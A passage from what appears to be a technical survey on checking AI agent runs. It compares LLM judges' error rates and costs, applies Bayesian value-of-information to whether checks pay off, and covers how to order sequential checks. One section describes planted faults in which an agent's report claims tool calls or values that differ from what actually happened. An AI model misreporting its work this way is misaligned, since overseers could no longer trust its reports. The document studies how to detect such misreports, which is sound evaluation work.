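The main comparison covers 100 runs of a personal assistant agent and 2,586 criteria with human labels. All the judges in the table use GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf and Agent-as-a-Judge gather evidence with tools, Archipelago compares snapshots of the state before and after the run, and Autorubric reads only the final response. A false accept here is an unmet criterion that the judge marked as met.

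| Judge | Can inspect | False accepts | False rejects | F1 | Total cost | Cost per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State, trace | 3% | 2% | 0.96 | $298 | 11.5¢ |
| Gandalf | State | 6% | 4% | 0.92 | $388 | 15.0¢ |
| Archipelago | State | 8% | 4% | 0.92 | $2,058 | 79.6¢ |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State, trace | 14% | 60% | 0.52 | $235 | 9.1¢ |
| Autorubric | Neither | 17% | 31% | 0.65 | $76 | 2.9¢ |

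Access alone is not enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both sources and still did worse than the judge that had access to neither. Its fixed workflow was designed for coding tasks and may suit a personal assistant poorly.

Archipelago used only about a fifth more input tokens than Sauron but cost seven times as much. Caching probably explains part of the difference, since providers charge less for text repeated from an earlier call. In a later test with the same model, 80% of Sauron's input came from the cache, compared with 16% of Archipelago's.

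Sanayei and colleagues also split the criteria into 411 about process, such as whether the agent used a required source, and 2,175 about outcome:

| Judge | F1, process | F1, outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Autorubric | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Sauron's lead over Gandalf is larger on process, as expected, because Gandalf could not see the trace. Surprisingly, Gandalf still reached 0.90. Some actions leave evidence in the state, and a judge can guess others correctly from the agent's reply, but only if the agent reports honestly.

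Sauron's developers ran this comparison on an internal corpus at their company, Scale AI. One agent, Claude Opus 4.8, produced all the runs. The developers had tuned Sauron's budgets on 50 other runs from the same corpus, while the other judges mostly kept their default settings. Sauron's lead of 0.04 over Gandalf could therefore be smaller on other data, or if Gandalf also had the trace. The much larger gap between these two and the judge that reads only the reply is less likely to disappear.

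Sauron's verdicts still differed from the annotators' on 65 criteria, and 62 of these differences were about how to read the criterion rather than about the evidence. For example, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026. The agent's text gave only "May 22", which the annotators accepted but Sauron did not. Clearer criteria would prevent some of these errors without adding tokens or latency to each run.

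### Planted faults

Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in other runs from the corpus, because honest reports can make a judge without access look better than it is. In some runs, they deleted a tool call but kept its result in the state. In others, they changed a stored value but not the agent's report of it, or added a claim about something the agent had never done. Each of the 637 faulty versions has a matching clean version.

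| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |

Without the trace, Gandalf and Autorubric could hardly tell faulty runs from clean ones. Pasting the full trace into Autorubric's single call made it far more accurate but about 13 times as expensive. It then caught every case of a call the agent made too late, which was Sauron's weakest category.

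When the stored value differed from the reported one, Autorubric's verdicts were almost the reverse of the correct ones. It did badly because it cannot see the state, but a judge that sees no difference between two versions should still perform at chance. The wording of these cases may therefore have pushed it towards the wrong answer.

The test also suits Sauron's design, because several of the planted faults match Sauron's claim types, such as missing tool calls, the order of events and mismatches between trace and state. Real failures would more often fit none of Sauron's claim types, so 97% is probably optimistic.

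### The same model with and without access

The judges compared so far differ in many ways at once. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of tool access by testing the same model with and without it. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For the research tasks, the judge could browse the web to check answers. For the other tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then inspect with tools.

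The error rates below are simple averages over the benchmark's seven groups of tasks. F1 here treats success as the positive class, so it isn't comparable with Sauron's F1.

| Model | Access | False accepts | False rejects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 37% | 42% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 26% | 29% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 38% | 33% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 34% | 15% | 0.77 |

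Access raised F1 by about 0.13 for both models. For DeepSeek, nearly all the benefit came from accepting more good runs, and on one group of web research tasks its false accept rate rose from 21% to 36%. A team that wants access mainly to reject bad runs should therefore measure false accepts separately before adopting it.

The gain also depends on the task. GPT-5-mini improved by 0.31 on presentations, where the layout is hard to infer from a list of clicks, but by only 0.02 on databases. In a smaller test with other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse on file tasks when it had tools.

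Judges with access seldom failed because they didn't look for evidence. In most groups, most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading tool output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found every duplicate and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but still accepted the agent's reading as defensible.

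More reasoning effort did not reliably improve GPT-5-mini's F1, which was 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised F1 on the tasks where Shi and colleagues varied the limit, with the largest gains when the limit was low. They report no costs for any of these settings.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A team that wants to repair an agent also needs to know where a run failed. The TRAIL dataset tests whether a judge can find the 841 errors that experts marked in 148 traces. Its own judge reads the whole trace in one call and must list every error with its location.

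Jia and colleagues, at the software company Snowflake, divided this job among specialised judges. One checks for steps that contradict earlier ones. Others check for wasted effort or assess the plan's quality, whether the agent followed it, which tools the agent chose and how it called them. On 59 of the traces, these judges together identified 95% of 281 errors and located 86%, while TRAIL's judge identified 55% and located 49%.

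Part of this gain arises because an error counted as found if any judge caught it, and because each judge had instructions and examples written for its job. More judges also raise more false alarms. The tool-call judge was right in 88% of the cases it flagged, but the plan-quality judge was right in only 37%. A developer who reviews every flag by hand may accept that many false alarms, but an automatic filter should use only the precise judges. Each judge also reads the trace, so six judges use roughly six times the input tokens of one, before any discount for caching.

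Sauron also does better than TRAIL's judge, but its method of searching saves little here, because a judge may have to read a whole run to establish that it contains no error of some kind. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the 117 traces of research tasks, Sauron found 73% of the error locations, against 55% for TRAIL's judge using the same model. Over all 148 traces, Sauron cost $5.68 per trace and TRAIL's judge cost $2.74. With a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron found 77% for $1.36 per trace. On the 31 coding traces, Sauron with Sol gave both the right location and the right type for only 10% of the errors.

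### When to pay for access

Reading the text is enough when the criterion concerns the text itself. The shop's email contains everything needed to judge its politeness, so searching the order table wouldn't help. Sauron instructs its investigator to decide such criteria from the reply alone and stop.

One call can also be enough when the evidence is elsewhere, if somebody knows in advance where to find it. To check the amount in each refund email, a program can copy the payment result into the judge's input, as in the example at the start. This takes a few lines of code and very few tokens, and the judge no longer has to rely on what the agent says the amount was.

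A judge that searches is worth paying for when the evidence could be in many places, or when tasks vary too much for anyone to write that code, as with a personal assistant that audits subscriptions one day and prepares a briefing the next. In such cases, a small model with access is usually better value than a large one without it. Sauron reached an F1 of 0.91 for $7.80, or 0.3 cents per criterion, using GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the comparison. Autorubric with the much larger Sol reached 0.65 for nearly ten times as much. *AJ-Bench* found a smaller advantage for access. DeepSeek with access scored 0.77, against 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model without it.

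## How much a check tells for its cost

To decide whether a check is worth a price such as Sauron's 11.5 cents per criterion, the shop needs to know how much the verdict would change its opinion of a run and whether it would then do anything different.

### From a verdict to a belief

Suppose that 60% of the agent's refunds are right. Before any check, the shop should therefore give each refund a probability of 0.6 of being right. This starting belief, *b*, is the *prior*. If a check passes the refund, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new belief:

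```
                             b × P(pass | right)
P(right | pass) = -----------------------------------------------
                  b × P(pass | right) + (1 − b) × P(pass | wrong)
```

The numerator is the share of all refunds that are right and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass, right or wrong. After a fail verdict, the same formula applies with "fail" in place of "pass".

The verdict moves the belief only if the check treats right and wrong runs differently. The *informativeness gap* measures this difference:

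```
gap = P(pass | right) − P(pass | wrong)
```

If the gap is 0, the verdict doesn't change the belief. For a check that always gives a verdict, the gap equals 1 minus the false accept rate minus the false reject rate. Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is the same measure as Yin and colleagues' normalised balanced accuracy, except that Youden's J has a maximum of 1 instead of 100.

Here are three invented checks for the refund, all starting from the 60% prior:

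| Check | Cost | Right runs passed | Wrong runs passed | Gap | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 1 | 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 61% | 0% |
| State query | 5 | 98% | 30% | 0.68 | 83% | 4% |
| Judge | 50 | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 87% | 16% |

Counting can verify how likely a refund is to be right after the state query passes or fails it. Of 1,000 refunds, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The query passes 588 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones, so 588 of the 708 refunds it passes, or 83%, are right. It fails 12 right refunds and 280 wrong ones, so only 4% of the refunds it fails are right.

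Failing the schema check is conclusive evidence that a run is wrong, but only 2% of runs fail it. A pass raises the estimated probability that the run is correct from 60% to 61%.

### Information per unit of cost

Information theory offers a way to put these changes on one scale. The uncertainty in a belief *b*, its *entropy*, is:

```
H(b) = −b × log2(b) − (1 − b) × log2(1 − b)
```

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at a belief of 50% and 0 when the shop is certain either way. At 60% it is 0.971 bits. The information in a check is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, where each verdict counts as often as it occurs. For the state query, this is:

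```
0.971 − (0.708 × 0.657 + 0.292 × 0.247) = 0.434 bits
```

| Check | Cost | Information (bits) | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| State query | 5 | 0.434 | 0.087 |
| Judge | 50 | 0.388 | 0.008 |

The state query gives the most information per unit of cost here, over three times as much as the schema check. The judge costs ten times as much as the query and provides less information, although its gap is slightly larger. The two measures differ because the gap weights both kinds of error equally, while entropy gives more weight to a nearly conclusive verdict, such as a fail from the query.

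These figures depend on the prior. If 99% of refunds were right, the shop's uncertainty before checking would be only 0.081 bits, so even a perfect check could provide no more than that.

### When a verdict would change the decision

A check can provide plenty of information and still be useless if its result doesn't affect a decision. For example, the shop gains nothing from checking a refund that it would release whether the check passed or failed.

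To put a value on a check, let one unit of cost be one cent. The shop can either release a refund or hand it to a clerk, who always settles it correctly and costs $2. Releasing a wrong refund loses an amount *L*. The shop picks whichever option has the lower expected cost, so the value of a check is:

```
cost(b) = min( (1 − b) × L,  $2 )

value = cost(b)
        − P(pass) × cost(belief after a pass)
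        − P(fail) × cost(belief after a fail)
        − price of the check
```

The results for three sizes of loss are as follows:

| Loss from a wrong refund | Best choice without a check | Schema check | State query | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Release | −1¢ | −5¢ | −50¢ |
| $5 | Either | +5¢ | +77¢ | +34¢ |
| $16 | Clerk | −1¢ | −5¢ | −50¢ |

If a wrong refund loses the shop $1.50, none of these checks is worth paying for. A refund that fails the state query is 96% likely to be wrong, but releasing it has an expected loss of $1.44, less than the clerk's $2. If a wrong refund loses the shop $16, the shop would call the clerk even after a pass, because the refund is still 17% likely to be wrong, for an expected loss of $2.71.

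At $5, the two options cost the same, so any information can change the decision. The value of a check, before subtracting its price, is then the clerk's cost times the prior times the gap. That is $2 × 0.6 × 0.68, or 82 cents, for the state query, and 84 cents for the judge. By this measure, the judge is slightly more valuable than the query, even though it provides fewer bits. A team should calculate this value directly if it knows its stakes, and use bits only if it doesn't.

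Two checks can be valuable together when neither is alone. If the state query and the judge both pass a $16 refund, and their errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong falls to 4%. The expected loss is then 69 cents, low enough to release the refund. If the shop runs the query first and the judge only after a pass, the average total cost is $1.68 per refund, compared with $2 for always calling the clerk. (Finding the best order for several checks takes a further calculation.)

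Language models often misjudge whether a check is worth running. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave models the option of testing a collaborator before relying on it. In one set of 74 scenarios, the best choice was to skip the test in 32 and run it in 42. Many tests had no value because no result could change the next decision. In another case, the test was useful, but its cost exceeded its benefit. Six of the seven models ran it anyway, raising the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Models also skipped tests that were worth running. A few lines of code can weigh a test's benefit against its cost instead, if somebody supplies the error rates and the losses.

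### Stakes that are too low or too high

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that the pattern in the refund table also holds for agents that act on facts they stored earlier. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

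Let *p* be the probability that the stored fact is false, θ the loss from acting on a false fact, and κ the cost of declining to act. A check confirms or refutes the fact. Call the probability that the fact is false *p*⁺ after a confirmation and *p*⁻ after a refutation. As the loss θ grows, the best choice changes from acting without a check, to checking, to declining without a check:

- If θ is below κ/*p*⁻, the agent would act even after a refutation, so the check is pointless.
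- If θ is above κ/*p*⁺, the agent would decline even after a confirmation, so the check is again pointless.
- In between, the check can change the decision, and is worth buying if its price is low enough.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is out of date, the check is right 90% of the time, and declining costs $2. If the check refutes the address, the chance that it is out of date rises to 69%. If the check confirms it, the chance falls to 2.7%. Even a free check is then useful only if acting on an outdated address would lose between $2.89 and $74, because outside that range the result wouldn't change the decision. The range is narrower if the check costs money, and it disappears if the price is high enough.

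The proof assumes a single check that is equally reliable on true and false facts and better than a coin flip. Only the loss varies, and the agent can always decline at a fixed cost. The upper limit exists because the check is imperfect. A perfect check remains worth buying however large the loss, if its price is below (1 − *p*)κ, which is $1.60 in this example. Above that price, the agent should decline when the loss is large. A second, independent check can also raise the upper limit, as it did for the $16 refund.

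A check helps only if some of its verdicts would make the agent switch to another action. Wang and colleagues also warn against valuing a check by how much it reduces the risk of an action the agent has already chosen. The average reduction is always zero, even before subtracting the tokens and time the check uses. In the refund example, the chance of an error is 17% after a pass and 96% after a fail, but weighted by how often each verdict occurs, these average 40%, the same as before the check.

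Their system, AMV-Guard, applies this calculation before an agent takes an action with lasting consequences. One test varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored evidence fixed, with 500 cases at each level. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the cases with a low loss, 15.8% with a medium loss and 62.8% with a high loss. At the high level it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level, however, both versions allowed them in 64.2% of cases. The formula relies on the losses a team sets, so setting them too low will result in too few checks.

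On ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than a version that chose its checks in advance from the same information. Neither version let a harmful action through, but AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases. On development data, a version that looked only one check ahead carried out just 17% of the safe actions. Looking two checks ahead raised this to 100%, because some checks were useful only in pairs, but it also raised average spending on checks from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

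When Wang and colleagues moved the decision rule to AppWorld, the savings were smaller, with the cost of checking falling by 21%. But 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that the rule had approved, and task success was 28.0%, against 30.5% for the version with checks chosen in advance. With only 100 tasks, the difference in success could be due to chance.

### Bayesian control of coding agents

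*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these ideas on coding agents. Its controller estimates the probability *b* that the current code is correct. At each step, it can run a lightweight check, request a new attempt, run a more resource-intensive final test, or stop. Correct code earns a reward *R* only if it goes through the final test, which has a cost *C*. Running the final test therefore has an expected value of *bR* − *C*, and is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *C*/*R*.

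Papamarkou and colleagues tried six code-writing models on nine benchmarks, for 54 combinations. They used three lightweight checks, which they call critics. The syntax critic tests whether each changed file is valid Python. The public-test critic runs the tests that come with the task. The model critic, by default Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the task and the code change and answers only "pass" or "fail". The final test is usually a hidden test suite.

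The table shows results for code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each critic's cell gives its gap, followed by its median running time. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval+ contain short function-writing tasks, and HumanEvalFix contains bug-fixing tasks.

| Benchmark | Right at first attempt | Syntax | Public tests | Model critic | Time of final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
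| LiveCodeBench, medium | 17% | 0.00; <0.001 s | 0.91; 0.059 s | 0.03; 1.74 s | 0.25 s |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 7% | −0.05; 0.001 s | 0.75; 0.062 s | 0.13; 1.74 s | 0.30 s |
| MBPP+ | 79% | 0.01; <0.001 s | 0.35; 0.063 s | 0.28; 1.24 s | 0.05 s |
| HumanEval+ | 91% | 0.03; <0.001 s | 0.54; 0.037 s | 0.19; 1.14 s | 0.02 s |
| HumanEvalFix | 90% | 0.22; 0.021 s | 0.95; 0.021 s | 0.94; 1.84 s | 0.043 s |

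The syntax check barely distinguished right programs from wrong ones in most of this code, because modern models nearly always write code that parses, whether or not it solves the problem. On MBPP+, HumanEval+ and the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the gap in pass rates between right and wrong programs was at most about 0.1 for every model, with one exception.

That exception was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, with a syntax gap of 0.50 on the easy problems and 0.80 on the medium and hard ones. Syntax gaps were also large in several combinations on SWE-Bench, reaching 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one version. Papamarkou and colleagues don't explain these cases, but a model whose failed attempts often end in broken or incomplete files would produce such a gap. A team should therefore measure the syntax check on its own agent before dropping it, especially since the check takes almost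 no time or tokens.

Public tests predicted hidden test results well on LiveCodeBench, where their gaps were large. On MBPP+ they missed many faults that the hidden tests caught, and their gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.45 across the six models. The model critic was weak on most competition problems but strong on HumanEvalFix, where the description gave it enough context to judge the change.

Papamarkou and colleagues then varied the cost of the final test and the reward over a grid of 130 settings for each of the 54 combinations, and recorded the best policy each time. Three regions emerged, depending on the ratio *C*/*R*:

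| Cost of final test ÷ reward | Policy that usually did best |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Run the final test on every attempt |
| About 0.1 to 1 | Run it only if the public tests pass |
| Above about 1 | Update a belief from all the critics |

Below 0.1, the critics use nearly as many resources as the final test, and skipping the test risks losing a correct solution. Between 0.1 and 1, a public test with a gap of 0.7 or more is often enough to decide. One pass raises the belief above *C*/*R*, and the other critics' verdicts rarely bring it back down, so they have no value. Above 1, according to Papamarkou and colleagues, the controller does better than the alternatives by combining several weak signals into a sharper belief.

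The paper's own formula casts doubt on the last explanation. If the final test's cost exceeds the reward, running it produces a net loss even on code that is certainly correct, so the best policy is to stop immediately without running any critics. The controller beats the simpler policies in this region mainly because it is allowed to stop without running the final test.

The SWE-Bench results look similar, although the ratio there was 0.9. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Lite, 21% of first attempts were right, so testing all of them would lose about 69 units per task (0.21 × 100 − 90). The Bayesian controllers scored 67 units better than that policy, which is close to zero, the score for doing nothing. Combining weak signals can help only when the ratio is below 1 and the signals together can raise the estimated probability that an attempt is right above that ratio. This may have happened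 on MBPP+, where the Bayesian controllers took the lead once the ratio neared 1.

The measured times also support a simpler policy than these assumed costs do. Outside SWE-Bench, the final test took a median of at most 0.3 seconds, while the model critic took over a second. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, the final test was even faster than the public tests. If only time matters, a team with such a test should just run it. SWE-Bench is different because some of its test suites took about eleven minutes, although others failed in under a second.

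Keeping a belief does not guarantee a good policy either. One of the two controllers assumes that any new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. When the final test used few resources, this controller scored 7 to 19 units below always testing for five of the six models on the medium LiveCodeBench problems. The other controller plans up to three steps ahead and uses measured rates at which new attempts fix or break the code. It scored about 2 units above always testing for most models.

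The belief is also useful for ranking finished work. In a test with a separate coding agent, Papamarkou and colleagues measured how well the belief and the plain share of checks passed each identified wrong programs (higher is better). On hard problems, the belief scored 0.91 and the share of passes 0.75, because Bayes' rule gives weak checks less weight. On medium problems, the share of passes was slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.82.

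### Running the same check again

A team that doesn't trust one verdict can run the same check again. Each repeat adds less information than the one before, even if the errors are independent, because the earlier verdicts have already removed much of the uncertainty. In the refund example, the judge's first verdict provides 0.39 bits, the second 0.20 and the third 0.13, and each costs 50 cents.

In practice, repeating a check adds less information than this, because a model often makes the same mistake again. In the example, two independent passes would raise the belief to 97%, but if the second verdict always matched the first, the belief would stay at 87%.

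*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges 50 times on each question and took the majority verdict as the reference. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials on average, and 95% took 11. For easy questions, 1 trial was enough for 90% and 3 were enough for 95%. These figures measure only stability, since the majority of 50 verdicts can also be wrong.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that five judges were worth about two independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22 of a vote. On two of the three datasets, the best single judge beat the whole panel. The overlap may differ on agent runs, but a team shouldn't multiply the error rates of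 several judges as if they were independent.

A repeat is also unnecessary when most cases are clear. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studied how to choose repairs for failed agents. One experiment used 60 failed runs by a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in a simulated household. A larger model read each run, picked one step to change and proposed two alternative actions for that step. The agent then continued from each proposal three times, and the researchers applied the more successful proposal if it had worked in at least two of the three attempts.

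This procedure raised the agent's chance of success by 0.32, compared with 0.22 for applying the first proposal unchecked. A single replay of each proposal, in which the agent always took its most probable output, did about as well (0.31) with a third of the runs. Of the 120 proposals, 65 failed in all three trials and 28 succeeded in all three. Only 27 had mixed results, so the extra trials could seldom correct anything.

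One replay was not enough when Liao and Liang faced the harder task of picking the best of many candidate repairs at three different steps. It did 0.13 worse than five ordinary trials per candidate, while three trials did only 0.02 worse. Repeats are more useful for ranking good candidates than for rejecting hopeless ones because ranking requires finer distinctions.

More trials cannot fix a check that measures the wrong thing. Liao and Liang also selected repairs for the small agent by having a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, carry them out. Twenty trials per candidate with the larger model led to choices about as good as one trial with the small agent did, but took more than 30 times as much computing time. The larger model could succeed after repairs that did not help the small one.

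A different kind of check may also add little if an earlier check already catches most of the faults. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent completed 50% of a set of airline tasks without any checks, 68% with executable checks alone, and 72% when a model also judged its actions. The increase from 68% to 72% comes from a single trial and could be noise. But the model cost between $0.0003 and $0.0017 per task, so even a small real gain could justify using it. A general-purpose judge from a commercial provider, at $0.0127 to $0.0231 per task, would need a larger gain to justify its cost.

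### What to measure, and on how many runs

To calculate a check's value, a team needs the share of runs that are correct, the check's pass rates on correct and incorrect runs, its price, and the cost of each possible mistake. Setting the cost of mistakes is a business decision, but the team must estimate the rates from runs with reliable labels.

The number of wrong runs in the labelled sample usually limits how accurately the false accept rate can be estimated. Suppose the shop labels 100 refunds, 40 of them wrong, and the state query passes 12 of those 40. The estimated false accept rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. Narrowing this to 5 points either way would take around 320 wrong runs. If only 5% of refunds were wrong, a random sample would need about 6,500 refunds to include that many.

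Random sampling is therefore a slow way to learn about a reliable agent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates budgets of 20, 100 and 200 human labels on randomly chosen cases. If 5% of runs are wrong, 20 labels would include one wrong run on average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two pass rates separately, one from cases labelled right and the other from cases labelled wrong, so neither rate requires a random sample of all runs. The shop could add wrong refunds from old complaints, if they resemble the usual errors, and use a small random sample only to estimate how common errors are.

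Small samples are especially misleading when a verdict is rare. Suppose the schema check fails none of 60 right refunds and 2 of 40 wrong ones. Taken literally, these counts mean that any refund failing the check is certainly wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues avoid this false certainty by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group. The estimated fail rates become 1/62 for right refunds and 3/42 for wrong ones, and the belief that a refund is right after a fail becomes 25% rather than 0%. If the shop knows that a malformed call can never produce a right refund, it should use that knowledge instead, but it has no such guarantee for a judge.

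An error in the estimates matters only if it could change the decision. With a $5 loss, the state query is worth between 60 and 93 cents across the confidence interval, so the shop should run it either way. With a $10 loss, the query is worth 17 cents if its false accept rate is 30%, but nothing if the rate is 44%, because the shop would then call the clerk even after a pass. More labels would be useful only with the $10 loss.

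Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, reach a similar conclusion about repairs. If an agent keeps revising its work, it can also damage work that was right. Let α be the chance that a repair fixes wrong work and β the chance that it breaks right work. The expected gain from one more repair is:

```
gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β
```

If we ignore the tokens and time a repair takes, the agent should continue only while *b* is below α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30% of wrong refunds (α) and break 10% of right ones (β), it should stop once *b* reaches 75%. A pass from the judge brings *b* to 87%, so the agent should stop. It should try a repair after a fail, which brings *b* to 16%.

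Wu and colleagues estimate α and β from at most 300 labelled pairs of work before and after a repair. The estimates only need to give the right sign for the gain, so they can be rough when the belief is far from the stopping point. In a deliberately difficult setting with school maths problems, this rule made 0.72 repairs on average, and its accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of always making five repairs. But when the check's gap is close to zero, the estimates become unreliable and can give the wrong sign.

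Poor probabilities can severely weaken a check. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores attached to its stored facts, it allowed harmful actions in 65.8% of cases. Correcting the scores with a tenth of their training data cut the rate to 3.4%, and using a quarter cut it to zero. AMV-Guard still held back 14% of the safe actions with a quarter of the data, and let all of them through only with half.

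Even accurate rates may not apply to a different agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the same judges' gaps on answers by two models. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a gap of 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5's on maths questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions. A small gap also magnifies errors when a team estimates an agent's success rate from a judge's verdicts, because the variance of the usual correction grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, it should label some of the new agent's refunds before it relies on the old rates.

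## Ordering checks and passing hard cases on

A shop that runs several checks on each refund can skip the remaining checks as soon as one fails. The average tokens and time used per refund therefore depend on the order of the checks.

### The order with the lowest cost

Factories had to choose the order of their checks long before AI agents existed. An item had to pass a series of inspections, and the factory rejected it at the first failure. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price posed the problem in 1959 and proposed comparing every possible order. In 1960, Mitten found a much faster method, which is to divide each test's cost by the probability that it rejects an item and run the tests from the smallest ratio to the largest. This assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that one test's result doesn't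 change the probabilities for the others.

To prove the rule, take any order and look at two neighbouring checks, *i* and *j*. Let *c* be a check's cost, *r* its probability of rejecting a run, and *s* the share of runs that get as far as this pair. The expected cost of the pair is:

```
i first:     s × ( c_i + (1 − r_i) × c_j )
j first:     s × ( c_j + (1 − r_j) × c_i )

difference:  s × ( c_i × r_j − c_j × r_i )
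```

The difference is negative if *c_i*/*r_i* is smaller than *c_j*/*r_j*, so the check with the smaller ratio should go first. Swapping the two doesn't affect any other check. The earlier ones have already run, and the later ones receive only runs that pass both *i* and *j*, which is the same share either way. Any order that breaks the rule has two adjacent checks in the wrong order, and swapping them uses less of the budget. Repeating this until no such pair remains produces Mitten's order.

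Here are the ratios for the shop's three checks, with costs in cents and 60% of refunds right:

| Check | Cost | Refunds rejected | Cost ÷ probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State query | 5 | 29.2% | 17 |
| Schema check | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| Judge | 50 | 38% | 132 |

Checking costs an average of 40.8 cents per refund in this order, compared with 53.7 cents if the judge runs first. The schema check is the cheapest, but it comes second because it rejects so few refunds. Running it first would raise the average to 41.0 cents, so starting with the cheapest check would add only 0.2 cents per refund here.

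The order doesn't affect which refunds the shop accepts, since each refund must pass all three checks. The rule also doesn't determine whether a check is worth including. Without the schema check, the other two would cost 40.4 cents. Adding it catches about 1.2 more wrong refunds per 1,000, at roughly $3.40 each. Because the rule counts every rejection, including false ones, a check that rejects a lot of good work can end up near the front. A team should decide which checks to use before sorting them.

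Agents can often retry after a failed check, for example by rewriting an email. Grieshop describes an extension by Miller for this case, which divides the expected cost of all the tries at a check by the probability that they all fail. Checks whose failures are easy to fix therefore run later. The extension assumes that a retry leaves earlier results intact, but an agent that rewrites an email to make it more polite may also change the amount stated in it, and then the earlier checks have to run again.

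### Checks that depend on each other

The shop's checks are correlated because they all tend to pass correct refunds and fail incorrect ones. A refund that passes the state query is 83% likely to be correct, up from 60% before the query. The judge will therefore reject 22% of refunds that pass the query, compared with 38% of all refunds. The 40.8-cent figure includes this effect. Updating the ratios after the query passes gives 118 for the schema check and 229 for the judge, so the order stays the same.

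In other cases the update matters a lot. Suppose the shop adds a second state query that reads a copy of the database and always returns the same result as the first. Taken alone, it also rejects 29.2% of refunds for 5 cents, so Mitten's rule would place it second. But it would never reject a refund that the first query had passed, so it would add 3.5 cents per refund on average without catching any more errors. After each pass, a team should recalculate how often each remaining check rejects the runs that passed the earlier ones.

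Even that doesn't guarantee the best order. The literature review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known method finds it quickly when there are many tests. One published algorithm is guaranteed to find an order that uses at most four times the resources of the best one.

A team with only a handful of checks can compare every possible order. It runs every check once on a few hundred recorded agent runs, stores the verdicts, token counts and latencies, and calculates the average tokens and time each order would have used. Five checks have only 120 possible orders, and the method doesn't assume that the checks are independent. A fixed order is good enough because checking stops at the first failure, so whenever another check runs, all the earlier ones have passed.

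This changes if the rule for accepting a run mixes "and" with "or", as in "the query passes, and either the judge or a clerk approves". The best next check can then depend on earlier results. In *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026) give an example with four yes-or-no facts. Looking up three of them takes 1 unit of budget each, and the fourth takes 10. Looking up the fourth fact only when nothing else can settle the answer uses 4.5 units on average, while looking it up one step earlier uses 6.75. Their algorithm finds a plan with the lowest possible average, even when the facts are dependent. They also prove that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so an exact answer is realistic only for small sets of checks.

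### Rejecting on any failure or escalating

In a *cascade*, checks run in sequence, and only some cases go on to the next check, which uses more tokens or time. The rule for handling disagreements between two checks greatly affects the error rates. The table compares four such rules for the shop's query and judge, assuming that their errors are independent once we know whether a refund is right. Under the last rule, a clerk settles every refund that the query passes and the judge fails.

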